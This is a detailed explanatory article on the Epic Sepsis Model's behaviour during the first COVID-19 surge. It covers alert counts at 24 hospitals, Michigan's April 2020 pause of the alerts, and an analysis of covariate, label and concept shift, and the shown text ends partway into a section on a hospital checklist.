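# The Epic Sepsis Model in the First COVID-19 Surge: Rising Alerts, Dataset Shift and a Hospital's Decision to Pause

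## The Epic Sepsis Model and the pause at Michigan in April 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) is a statistical model that uses a hospital's electronic health records to estimate how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, and alerts staff when the estimate reaches a set level. It is made by Epic Systems, a US company that sells health-record software, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. In April 2020, a few weeks into the first surge of COVID-19 admissions, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Writers on medical AI have since cited the episode as a case of dataset shift, a mismatch between the patients a model is used on and those in the data used to build it. This interpretation combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that alerts rose, that the change in patients caused the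 rise, that the alerts were wrong, and, in some accounts, that nobody was monitoring a model whose workings were secret.

### Why hospitals look for sepsis early

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's inflammatory response to a severe infection becomes uncontrolled and damages the organs. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. The first treatments are fluids and antibiotics, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evidence linking starting both promptly to fewer deaths.

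Recognizing sepsis in time is harder than treating it, because symptoms such as fever, a fast heartbeat and confusion fit many other illnesses. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician and researcher, said in an interview for Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis after the fact but often cannot tell while it is unfolding. US federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, and one Medicare quality measure gives hospitals an incentive to treat it early.

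Older warning systems applied simple rules, such as the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, which count abnormal values of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) observed in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that machine-learned models such as the ESM were beginning to replace those rules. They added that no one had yet shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

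### From patient record to alert

Epic released the ESM in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of prediction model. Logistic regression gives every input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are the patient's data and the b's are weights estimated from past patients. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure adds a penalty for large weights, which limits the influence of chance patterns in the training data. Epic developed and validated the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The development data came from three health care organizations that Epic has not named, but Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) state in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before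 Onset of Treatment* that Michigan was not one of them. The weights in this original version stay the same even when the patient population changes.

More than 40 inputs go into the sum. In *AI Gone Astray*, a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues sort them into six groups: demographics, vital signs, recent laboratory results, diagnoses of chronic illness, medication orders, and the patient's current lines, drains, airways or wounds. Epic's code is not public, so they built a replica from the published list of inputs and public intensive-care records. The replica's demographic inputs were age, sex, ethnicity and marital status. The laboratory values included white blood cell count, platelets and creatinine (a marker of kidney function), the diagnoses included diabetes, hypertension and chronic lung disease, and the last group included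 central venous catheters, feeding tubes and surgical incisions. The replica gives a fair idea of the data involved, though Epic's exact variables and weights may differ.

Some of these inputs describe the patient's body, and others describe what staff have already done, which is a problem for an early warning system. When a clinician recognizes sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the model raises the score, as Singh explained in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*. A high score can therefore reflect what the doctor already suspects. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, using a standard measure of ranking on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ESM reached 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria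 for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also removed scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes (published descriptions differ) on a scale from 0 to 100. Singh, in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, described the score as the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. An alert goes out when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6 for the inpatient wards, and according to Singh, many other institutions used 5 or 6.

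A threshold of 6 is easy to cross. A patient with a score of 3 has odds of sepsis of 3 to 97, and a patient with a score of 6 has odds of 6 to 94, slightly more than double. In a logistic regression, any set of changes that adds about 0.7 to the weighted sum will raise the odds that much. A faster breathing rate, an abnormal blood count and a new antibiotic order could each supply part of that increase. If Singh's description of the score is correct, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in the next six hours, so a hospital that alerts at this threshold accepts many false alarms from the start in exchange for early warning.

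### How accurate the model was before the pandemic

Michigan researchers, including Andrew Wong and Singh, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, and their results illustrate the usual measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. According to a press summary from NHLBI, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the hospitalizations involved sepsis and the model missed 1,709 of them. It Caught the other 843, for a sensitivity of 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who trigger no alert, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* gives as 83%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the outcome. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, or roughly 7,000, and 843 of those involved sepsis, for a PPV of 12%. PPV was low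 because hospitalizations without sepsis outnumbered those with it by fourteen to one, so a false-alarm rate of 17% in the larger group produced far more alerts than a sensitivity of 33% in the smaller one. These three measures change with the alert threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the ranking measure mentioned above, does not. AUROC measures discrimination, as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It was 0.63 in the Michigan study, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk; in a well-calibrated model, about 6 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 6% develop the condition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026)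 describes both the discrimination and the calibration of the original ESM as poor in several outside validations.

A PPV of 12% meant that staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert on each patient.

Epic objected to the threshold in a statement to Healthcare IT News. It said that the researchers had picked a low value, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. But the researchers' value, 6, was the one Michigan used on its wards, and it was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases and would not have changed the AUROC.

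Different definitions of sepsis account for more of the gap between the two sets of results. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

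The accuracy figures also don't show whether a hospital is better off with the alerts. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in 2019 to standard sepsis care or to care in which an ESM flag also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the second group got antibiotics significantly faster, Relias Media reported. The setting differed considerably from an inpatient ward because the system sent a single alert, only in the emergency department, to someone with the authority to act on it. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, credited the care team, not the tool. At Michigan, Wong estimated that the model offered only a small gain over usual practice. Only about 7% of the patients with sepsis had been flagged by the model but not given timely antibiotics.

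### The pause

The Michigan validation was not published until June 2021, so the hospital did not have the published results when it paused the model in April 2020. COVID-19 patients were arriving, hospitals had canceled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average than usual. Nurses at Michigan reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable." These reports were qualitative, and Singh gave them as the main reason he and his colleagues later counted the alerts. They found 43% more alerts a day across 24 hospitals, which confirmed the rise the nurses had reported. The pause at Michigan coincided with this increase.

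Wong and colleagues date the pause to April 2020, between three and four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalization. That hospitalization must therefore have occurred between early March and early April.

The fullest statement about who decided to pause the model is in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021). The letter attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee and mentions that one of the signatories chairs it. Singh is a signatory, and the university's press release identifies him as the head of its Clinical Intelligence Committee, so this is almost certainly the same body. Michigan therefore had a standing group with the power to switch off a vendor's model, and that group acted within a month of the first COVID-19 patient. It is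 less clear what the group looked at before it acted, because the letter mentions no alert counts, no check of flagged patients against their diagnoses and no alternatives considered.

These accounts are also not independent of one another. Singh co-wrote the letter, the 24-hospital count, the study by Kamran and colleagues and the 2026 validation, and he is the person quoted in the press release. He is well placed to know what happened, but agreement among these texts adds little confirmation.

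Published accounts differ on whether Michigan retired the model or only paused its alerts. In July 2021 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the model "had to be deactivated" and that the committee had moved to "decommission" its use. In November 2021 Wong and colleagues wrote that the university had "paused" the alerts, and Singh used the same word in the press release. A pause in alerts is temporary and can leave the model running in the background, where the hospital can still study its scores. The later evidence favors "paused." Kamran and colleagues had ESM scores for adult hospitalizations from October 2018 through December 2020, eight months beyond the pause, which suggests that the software kept scoring patients while the alerts were off.

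The two papers also differ over the reason. The letter describes the alerts as "spurious" and presents dataset shift as the established cause. Four months later, the count says only that dataset shift could have produced the increase, and it lists the lack of an accuracy evaluation as a limitation. It also gives a reason for pausing that applies even if the alerts were accurate. Alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. A committee could reasonably have switched off the alerts on those grounds alone. The claim that Michigan turned off the model because it had stopped working relies on the letter and goes beyond what was measured.

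### How the alerts came back

Michigan later turned the alerts on again. In their 2026 validation of the model's second version, Wong and colleagues report that all four study sites, including Michigan, used the original model to trigger real-time alerts until they adopted version 2. Michigan's data for version 2 begin on November 11, 2024, immediately after that version went live there.

In the university's press release, Singh said in the present tense, "We use an alerting threshold of 6 at Michigan Medicine on the inpatient side." A reprint in Healthcare Purchasing News, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), is dated December 10, 2021. If Singh was describing current practice and not just the hospital's usual setting, the alerts had resumed within twenty months of the pause. Kamran and colleagues, who submitted their paper in July 2023, also describe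 alerts at 6 or higher as the hospital's practice. None of these texts gives the exact date the alerts resumed or any conditions the committee may have attached.

Michigan appears to have resumed the alerts with the same threshold and the same model. Both statements give the same threshold as before the pause. The 2026 paper calls the model the original one, its weights were static, and hospitals could not tune the model to their own past patients until Epic released version 2 in 2022. Michigan most likely turned the alerts back on once the surge had eased or staff could cope with the volume, although no published account confirms the reason.

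Version 2, unlike the original, is built from many small decision trees. At Michigan it reached an AUROC of 0.82, but its PPV was only 13% at a threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without alerts before the change, but they say they could not because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care. Michigan had paused the alerts four years earlier, during the pandemic. In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations still used the original model.

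Michigan is the only health system with a documented pause of ESM alerts in 2020. The study that counted alerts at 24 hospitals also covered NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis, but it mentions a pause only at Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* also mentions only Michigan's pause, and Epic did not comment in time for that article. Other hospitals may have acted without publishing anything about it, since a hospital that raised its threshold by a point or two for a few weeks that spring would have had little reason to write it up.

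## How many more alerts there were, and among how many patients

The main evidence for how large the increase was, and whether other hospitals had one too, is the 24-hospital count by Wong and colleagues. The nurses' complaints at Michigan could not show either. Across the 24 hospitals, alerts per day rose by 43%, and the proportion of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. That proportion depends heavily on which patients had left the hospitals.

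### The weekly figures

The researchers collected ESM scores between November 3, 2019, and April 25, 2020. COVID-19 reached the hospitals on different dates, so they counted weeks at each hospital from the start of the week of its first case (day 0), then added the hospitals' figures together. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The alert share is the number of alerts divided by the number of patients in hospital that day (the census).

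| Start of week, in days from first case | Census | Alerts per day | Alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| −14 | 10,001 | 956 | 9.6% |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the alert count ranged from 863 to 983 a day and the census from 10,001 to 10,364, so 1,363 alerts is far outside the usual variation.

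The 43% increase is between two single weeks, one that began 21 days before the first case (953 alerts a day) and one that began 21 days after it (1,363). The paper describes this as a comparison of "the 3 weeks before and after the first case," and Fierce Healthcare reported a 43% increase in the three weeks after the first case. Readers could take either description to mean three-week averages, but those rose by less than 3%, from 934 alerts a day over the three weeks before the week of the first case to 958 over the three weeks that began with that week.

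The difference arises because alerts rose late and fast. They hardly changed for the first two weeks, then rose by about half, from 911 a day in the week starting on day 7 to 1,363 a day in the week starting on day 21. Two weeks later there were 1,504 a day, 58% above the starting figure of 953. Growth had slowed by then, with only 26 more alerts a day in the final week than in the week before. The data end there, so they don't show how long alerts stayed high.

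Most of the fall in the hospitals' census happened before alerts rose much. Between the weeks starting on day 0 and day 14, the census fell by almost 3,000 patients, while daily alerts increased by 121. In the following week, the census fell by only 227 and daily alerts increased by 321. The alert share therefore rose at first mainly because there were fewer patients, and later mainly because there were more alerts.

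### Alert count and alert share

The more useful measure depends on who answers the alerts. If a rapid response team covers the whole hospital, its workload depends on the total number of alerts, which grew by 43%. A ward nurse looks after a roughly fixed number of patients, so the share of patients with alerts better reflects the nurse's workload. A nurse with five patients would have had a flagged patient about every second day at a share of 9.4%, and about one every day at 20.5%. This may be why nurses found the alerts untenable even though the hospitals were a third emptier than usual. These figures are averages across all wards, and nurses on wards with many high-scoring patients would have had more alerts.

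The share of patients with alerts is harder to interpret as evidence about the model, though, because it can rise without any more alerts. If a hospital sends home patients who would never have triggered an alert, the share rises because fewer patients remain.

A simple calculation separates the two effects. Between the weeks starting 21 days before and 21 days after the first case, the census fell by 3,525. Suppose first that none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert. All 953 alerts would then have remained, among 6,634 patients, for a share of 14.4%. The hospitals actually had 1,363 alerts, so 410 were extra. Now suppose instead that the missing patients would have triggered alerts at the average rate of 9.4%. Their absence would have removed about 331 alerts and left 622, which makes 741 of the 1,363 extra. In general, if r is the rate at which the missing patients would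 have triggered alerts,

extra alerts per day = 410 + 3,525 × r

The first case shows that the loss of patients could have raised the share by at most 5 percentage points, from 9.4% to 14.4%. The share rose by about 11 points, so the rest of the increase required more alerts.

Wong and colleagues write that canceled elective surgery and the higher average acuity (severity of illness) of the remaining patients can explain the increase in the share of patients with alerts. Having fewer healthy patients in the hospital raises the average acuity but adds no alerts. The explanation can account for additional alerts only if the "remaining" patients include new arrivals who were sicker than the people they replaced, or patients who would have been in the hospital anyway but were in worse condition than usual. COVID-19 patients are the obvious candidates for the first group.

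### Which patients were missing

Canceled surgeries suggest a low value of r, since patients admitted for planned operations are usually fairly well. Tumolo's *Dramatic Drop in US Hospital Admissions Occurred in Early Pandemic Months* describes research by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention covering more than 700 hospitals. Same-day surgery admissions were 73.3% lower in April 2020 than in April 2019, the largest decline among the services studied. However, same-day patients make up little of a hospital's census, so this figure is better evidence of the general halt in surgery than of who had occupied the 3,525 beds.

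The weekly counts also suggest that the first patients lost from the census seldom triggered alerts. From the week starting on day 0 to the next, the census fell by 1,237, but alerts fell by only 10 a day. At the average alert rate, losing that many patients would have cut alerts by about 116 a day. Alerts for early COVID-19 admissions may have offset part of the drop, but the study does not count them separately.

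Medicare records allow a rough estimate of how ill the missing patients were. In *Hospitalizations and Mortality From Non–SARS-CoV-2 Causes Among Medicare Beneficiaries at US Hospitals*, Dang, Thakker and colleagues (2022) tracked admissions for 20 common medical conditions, excluding patients with COVID-19. These admissions fell from 355,898 in April 2019 to 200,679 in April 2020. The proportion of patients who died within 30 days ranged from 8.9% to 10.2% a month in 2019 and had risen to 13.5% by April 2020.

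Those percentages imply about 27,000 deaths among patients admitted in April 2020, compared with about 32,400 a year earlier, based on the 9.1% mortality recorded for April to June 2019. Admissions fell by more than 155,000, but deaths fell by only about 5,400. If the care and condition of everyone else had stayed the same, the patients missing in 2020 would have had a mortality of about 3.5%, less than two-fifths of the 2019 rate.

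If alerts followed the same pattern, r would be about 3.6% and there would be about 540 extra alerts a day. This is only an illustration, because the risk of death is not the same as the chance of a score of 6, and the Medicare figures exclude surgical patients, whose absence would probably lower r further. An error in the other direction is also likely, because some of the higher mortality may have come from strained care or from patients who put off going to the hospital. In that case, the missing patients were less healthy than 3.5% suggests. Patients who arrived late and sicker could also have had higher sepsis scores, so some of the extra alerts may have been for people without COVID-19.

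Research from NYU Langone Health, one of the four systems in the alert count, also provides direct evidence that some of the missing patients were the kind a sepsis model is meant to flag. A University of Washington (2020) summary of the research lists septicemia, a serious bloodstream infection, among the admission diagnoses that declined significantly between March 22 and April 11, 2020. Healthcare Dive put the decline at more than 50%. Admissions for heart attacks and heart failure fell even more. Doctors may have recorded COVID-19 for some infected patients who would previously have had a septicemia diagnosis, but the decline is so large that it is implausible that the missing patients would have triggered no alerts.

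The number of extra alerts was therefore probably between 410 and 741 a day. The lower figure is a firm minimum for the two weeks compared, provided that the usual patients would not have produced more than 953 alerts. The upper figure is less certain because 3,525 is the net fall in patients. COVID-19 patients filled some of the 6,634 occupied beds, so more than 3,525 of the usual patients must have been absent. If, for illustration, 1,500 of the patients had COVID-19, about 5,025 usual patients were absent. Had they triggered alerts at the average rate, there would have been 881 extra alerts a day. At the lower rate derived from the Medicare data, there would have been about 590, which is within the original range.

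### Differences between hospitals

The 43% figure combines all the hospitals, and the large ones contribute the most patients and alerts. Wong and colleagues also plotted the alert share for each hospital. It generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more among the smaller ones. The paper gives no numerical breakdown by hospital or health system, so we can't tell how much of the total increase came from New York or how large the increase was at Michigan.

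Chance would make small hospitals look more varied even if the pandemic had affected all of them equally. A hospital with 100 patients and a 9% alert share has nine alerts a day, and random variation could easily raise or lower that by three, or a third. In a hospital with 900 patients and 81 alerts, the random variation is about nine alerts, or 11%. Weekly averages vary less, but the reduction is limited because many of the same patients are present from one day to the next. Some of the differences are probably real, since COVID-19 patients were unevenly distributed and a small hospital that transferred its sickest patients elsewhere might have seen its alert share fall.

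Singh said in the University of Michigan press release that the rise appeared to be common to many hospitals around the country. The study supports this for the larger hospitals in its sample, but the four systems are all built around major academic centers and were not randomly selected from the model's users.

### What the count leaves out

The researchers counted scores that reached 6, which may differ from the number of notifications staff received. They applied this threshold, Michigan's own setting, to every hospital so that they could compare them. A hospital with a threshold of 5 would have sent more alerts than the researchers counted. Its percentage increase could also have differed, because a patient whose score rose from 5 to 6 would count as a new alert in the study but would already have met that hospital's threshold.

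The same score can also mean different things in different places. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. They tested version 2, which each system had adjusted to its own patients, so the range does not apply to the original model. It still shows why using the same threshold everywhere makes the counts consistent but does not make the alerts equivalent.

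The study counted at most one alert per patient per day, but hospitals can set how soon the ESM may alert again on the same patient. One rule simulated in the 2026 validation silences further alerts for eight hours, which allows up to three a day. Under such a rule, staff could have received many more notifications than the study counted.

The daily limit also leaves repeat alerts in the total, so a patient who stays above the threshold for ten days counts ten times. If COVID-19 patients kept high scores for longer than the patients they replaced, the daily count would rise even if the number of newly flagged people did not. The published totals do not separate first alerts from repeats, although the difference matters to nurses, who may learn something new from a patient's first alert but probably not from the tenth.

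Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, but the study period continued, which creates another gap between scores and notifications. If the totals for the last two weeks include Michigan's scores, some of the 1,478 and 1,504 daily alerts never reached anyone.

The researchers did not check the alerts' accuracy, so the figures don't show how many of the extra alerts identified real cases of sepsis.

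The researchers also did not measure alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding to alerts when there are too many. Singh said in the University of Michigan press release that they had not measured it, although Fierce Healthcare reported that the number of alerts may have contributed to fatigue. That is plausible, but testing it would require records showing how often staff opened, dismissed or acted on alerts, and whether this changed as alerts increased.

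## Which kind of dataset shift COVID-19 brought

Dataset shift almost certainly caused the rise in alerts, if the term means only that the patients' data had changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the July 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues about the Michigan pause, uses a narrower definition, in which dataset shift occurs when a model "underperforms" because its development data do not match the data it meets in use. Wong and colleagues also define it as a loss of performance that follows a change in case mix. A count of alerts cannot establish dataset shift in this narrow sense because it does not measure performance. The broad definition is more useful here because it lets us ask separately whether the data changed and whether the change did any harm.

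### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines drift as any change over time in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y. It distinguishes three kinds, which can occur together. For a sepsis model, P(x) is how common an input pattern is, and P(y | x) is the risk of sepsis given that pattern. P(y) is how common sepsis is, and P(x | y) is how common an input pattern is among patients with sepsis or among those without it.

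In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. When a hospital cancels knee replacements and admits more old people with pneumonia, its mix of patients changes. This is a covariate shift if an 80-year-old with a given set of vital signs and blood results is at the same risk as before.

In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak of urinary infections in local nursing homes might double a hospital's sepsis cases, while the cases look the same as before.

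In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a hospital starts treating suspected infections several hours sooner, fewer patients with the same fever and blood count will develop sepsis, and a model trained on earlier patients will overstate their risk.

These definitions overlap. A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a label shift also changes P(y | x). If the odds of sepsis double across the hospital and nothing else changes, they double for every input pattern, so a pattern that carried a 12% risk now carries about 21%. The term concept shift is therefore most useful for changes that a different frequency of sepsis cannot explain, such as a fever now indicating something different.

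The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether a model's inputs cause the outcome or result from it, a distinction made by Dombrowski and colleagues. A sepsis model has both kinds of input. Central venous catheters and chronic illness make sepsis more likely, while a falling platelet count is often a result of it. Pure covariate shift best fits inputs that cause the outcome, and pure label shift best fits inputs that result from it, so a real change in a hospital's patients will rarely be either one alone.

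Authors also use the terms differently. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the pandemic as an example of concept drift because hospital admissions shifted toward higher-risk patients. Under the definitions above, that change is a covariate shift unless the risk for a given patient also changed.

### How a logistic regression scores a COVID-19 patient

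A small invented model can show what these shifts do to alerts. Like the original ESM it is a logistic regression with fixed weights, but it has only three yes-or-no inputs, and the numbers are made up:

log-odds of sepsis = −4.6 + 0.8 × fever + 0.8 × fast breathing + 1.0 × antibiotic order

On a scale from 0 to 100, a patient without fever, fast breathing or an antibiotic order scores 1.0. A patient with fever and fast breathing scores 4.7, and an antibiotic order raises that to 11.9. At a threshold of 6, only patients with all three trigger an alert, since fever and an antibiotic order without fast breathing give 5.7.

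If two patients have fever, fast breathing and a new antibiotic order, but one has bacterial pneumonia and the other has COVID-19, both score 11.9 because the formula has no term for the cause of a fever. The score comes from the training data, in which about 12 of every 100 patients with this pattern developed sepsis, and none of those patients had COVID-19.

Suppose that only 3 of every 100 COVID-19 patients with the pattern develop bacterial sepsis, and that COVID-19 patients now make up 60% of everyone who has it. The risk for the pattern as a whole is

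0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 3% = 6.6%

while the score is still 11.9. This is a concept shift. But if the model had a COVID-19 test result among its inputs, and a weight learned from enough earlier cases, the same events would be a covariate shift, in which a rare input value had become common. The kind of shift depends on the model's inputs as well as on the disease.

The next table applies these numbers to a hospital with 1,000 patients. Before the surge, 90 of them have all three signs. In two of the surge scenarios, the number rises to 200.

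| Invented scenario | Alerts | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 90 | 11 | 12% |
| Covariate shift only | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Concept shift only | 90 | 6 | 7% |
| Both | 200 | 13 | 7% |

Concept shift alone adds no alerts if the model's weights are fixed. The alert share is the sum of P(x), the distribution of inputs, over all input patterns that score at or above the threshold, and it does not depend on the outcome y. In its basic form, concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged, so counting alerts cannot detect it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls it the hardest kind of shift for any predictive model, since no training method can protect against arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and outcome.

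The alert counts from the 24 hospitals are therefore fairly strong evidence that the model's inputs changed. The ESM's weights were static and the researchers applied one threshold throughout, so the alert share could not have more than doubled unless the patients' recorded data had changed. The counts do not show whether patients with the same recorded data still had the same risk of sepsis.

### The two explanations in the letter

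Finlayson and colleagues attribute the spurious alerts at Michigan to "changes in patients' demographic characteristics associated with" the pandemic. In the next sentence, they call the episode a case in which dataset shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis." They present these as one explanation, but they are different kinds of shift. A change in patients' ages or sex alters P(x), while a change in what a fever implies about bacterial sepsis alters P(y | x).

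The two could have occurred together. If many more patients had fevers, there would be more alerts, and if fewer of those fevers led to bacterial sepsis, more of the alerts would be wrong. That combination would produce the last row of the table. But the extra patients would be those with fevers, and demographics have little to do with that combination.

Demographic change alone is a weak explanation for such a large rise. Kamran and colleagues report that the median age at Michigan was 62 years in hospitalizations with sepsis and 57 in those without, so age only loosely separated the two groups. A somewhat older population would probably raise scores a little, although nobody outside Epic knows how much weight the model gives to age. Finlayson and colleagues may have used "demographic" loosely, to include which illnesses people had. In the row on new demographics in their checklist for hospitals,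 they advise tracking both "demographic and phenotypic breakdowns" of the population, where a phenotype is a clinical profile.

The changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis is much more plausible. Viral fever had become common on the wards, and in Michigan hospitals that spring, fewer than 4% of COVID-19 patients had a confirmed bacterial infection when they arrived. But the letter gives no sepsis rate among feverish patients before or during the surge, and cites no source for either explanation. The direction of the change also depends on whether severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis.

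Wong and colleagues' more cautious explanation is that hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. This explanation requires only a covariate shift. The model could have been just as accurate for any given patient as it had been in February.

Sicker patients can explain the rise in alerts even if a fever is as likely to indicate sepsis as before. A change in that likelihood cannot explain the rise on its own, because alerts increase only when more patients have the signs.

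### Whether more sepsis could have doubled the alert share

Label shift would be the explanation most favorable to the model. If the surge brought more sepsis, a working model should have produced more alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the pre-pandemic Michigan validation, reported a sensitivity of 33% and a false-positive (false-alarm) rate of 17%, which can be used to test this explanation.

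In a pure label shift, patients with and without sepsis look as they did before, so both rates stay fixed and only the prevalence p, the share of hospitalizations with sepsis, can move:

alert share = 0.33p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.16p

At the sepsis prevalence in that study, just under 7%, the formula gives 18%, which matches the observed share of patients with alerts. Doubling that share would bring it to 36%. The formula gives only 33% even if every patient in the hospital has sepsis, so no increase in sepsis could double the share.

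The actual increase in sepsis was far below that limit. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) counted sepsis at five hospitals of Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the alert study. Of 29,615 admissions between March and May 2020, 5.0% involved sepsis from the coronavirus and another 7.4% involved presumed bacterial sepsis. If bacterial sepsis had been equally common before the pandemic, total prevalence rose from 7.4% to 12.4%, and the formula gives an alert share of 19.0%, up from 18.2%. PPV would have risen from 13% to 22%, making alerts more reliable, so a pure label shift cannot explain "spurious" ones.

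The ceiling of 33% has a weakness, however. The validation credited the model only with alerts before the onset of sepsis, while the count at 24 hospitals included alerts at any time. When Kamran and colleagues used every score up to discharge, sensitivity was 79% and PPV 16%, with sepsis in 4.9% of hospitalizations. From those figures the false-positive rate works out at about 21%, and the formula becomes

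alert share = 0.21 + 0.58p

In this version, the share can double from 24% to 48%, but only if nearly half of all hospitalizations involve sepsis. The rise in prevalence at Mass General Brigham would increase the share from about 25% to 28%.

Both formulas also count hospitalizations, while the 24-hospital study counted patients each day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many validations judge a model by patient instead of by prediction. One high score can then flag an entire stay, which helps explain why 18% of hospitalizations had an alert at Michigan but only about 9% of patients did on a given day across the 24 hospitals. Patients with sepsis also stay longer, with a median of 268 hours in Kamran and colleagues' data against 86 for other patients, so a rise in sepsis cases would affect the daily figures more than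 the figures per hospitalization.

No one has published the ESM's daily sensitivity and false-positive rate for these hospitals, but the growth in alerts that label shift could cause has a limit that doesn't depend on them. In a pure label shift, alerts on patients without sepsis do not become more common, so the alert share can't grow by a larger factor than the share of patients with sepsis. The alert share grew 2.2-fold, so the share of beds occupied by patients with sepsis would have had to grow at least 2.2-fold, and by more if the model raised any false alarms.

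In Shappell and colleagues' data, median stays were 10 days for coronavirus sepsis, 9 for presumed bacterial sepsis and 3 for everyone else. Weighting admissions by those stays gives a rough estimate that patients with sepsis filled about 31% of beds in spring 2020 instead of 19%, a 1.6-fold increase. The estimate uses medians where averages would be better, takes stays from the whole study period through 2022, and covers three months, which averages out the worst weeks. The true increase at the peak may have been larger, though a model with as many false alarms as the ESM would need far more than a 2.2-fold increase.

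The central assumption of label shift was also false in spring 2020. Among patients with coronavirus sepsis, 3.1% had a positive blood culture in their first two days, compared with 15.5% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis, and cancer was half as common. Patients without sepsis had also changed. Only 28% of COVID-19 hospitalizations in the study met its criteria for sepsis. Many of the others presumably had fever and fast breathing, and on the wards they replaced people recovering from planned operations. More sepsis probably contributed to the increase in the alert share, but most of it must have come from a change in what patients looked like.

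### Technology, population and behavior

Finlayson and colleagues sort dataset shift by its cause. Their checklist has 14 questions for hospitals in three groups.

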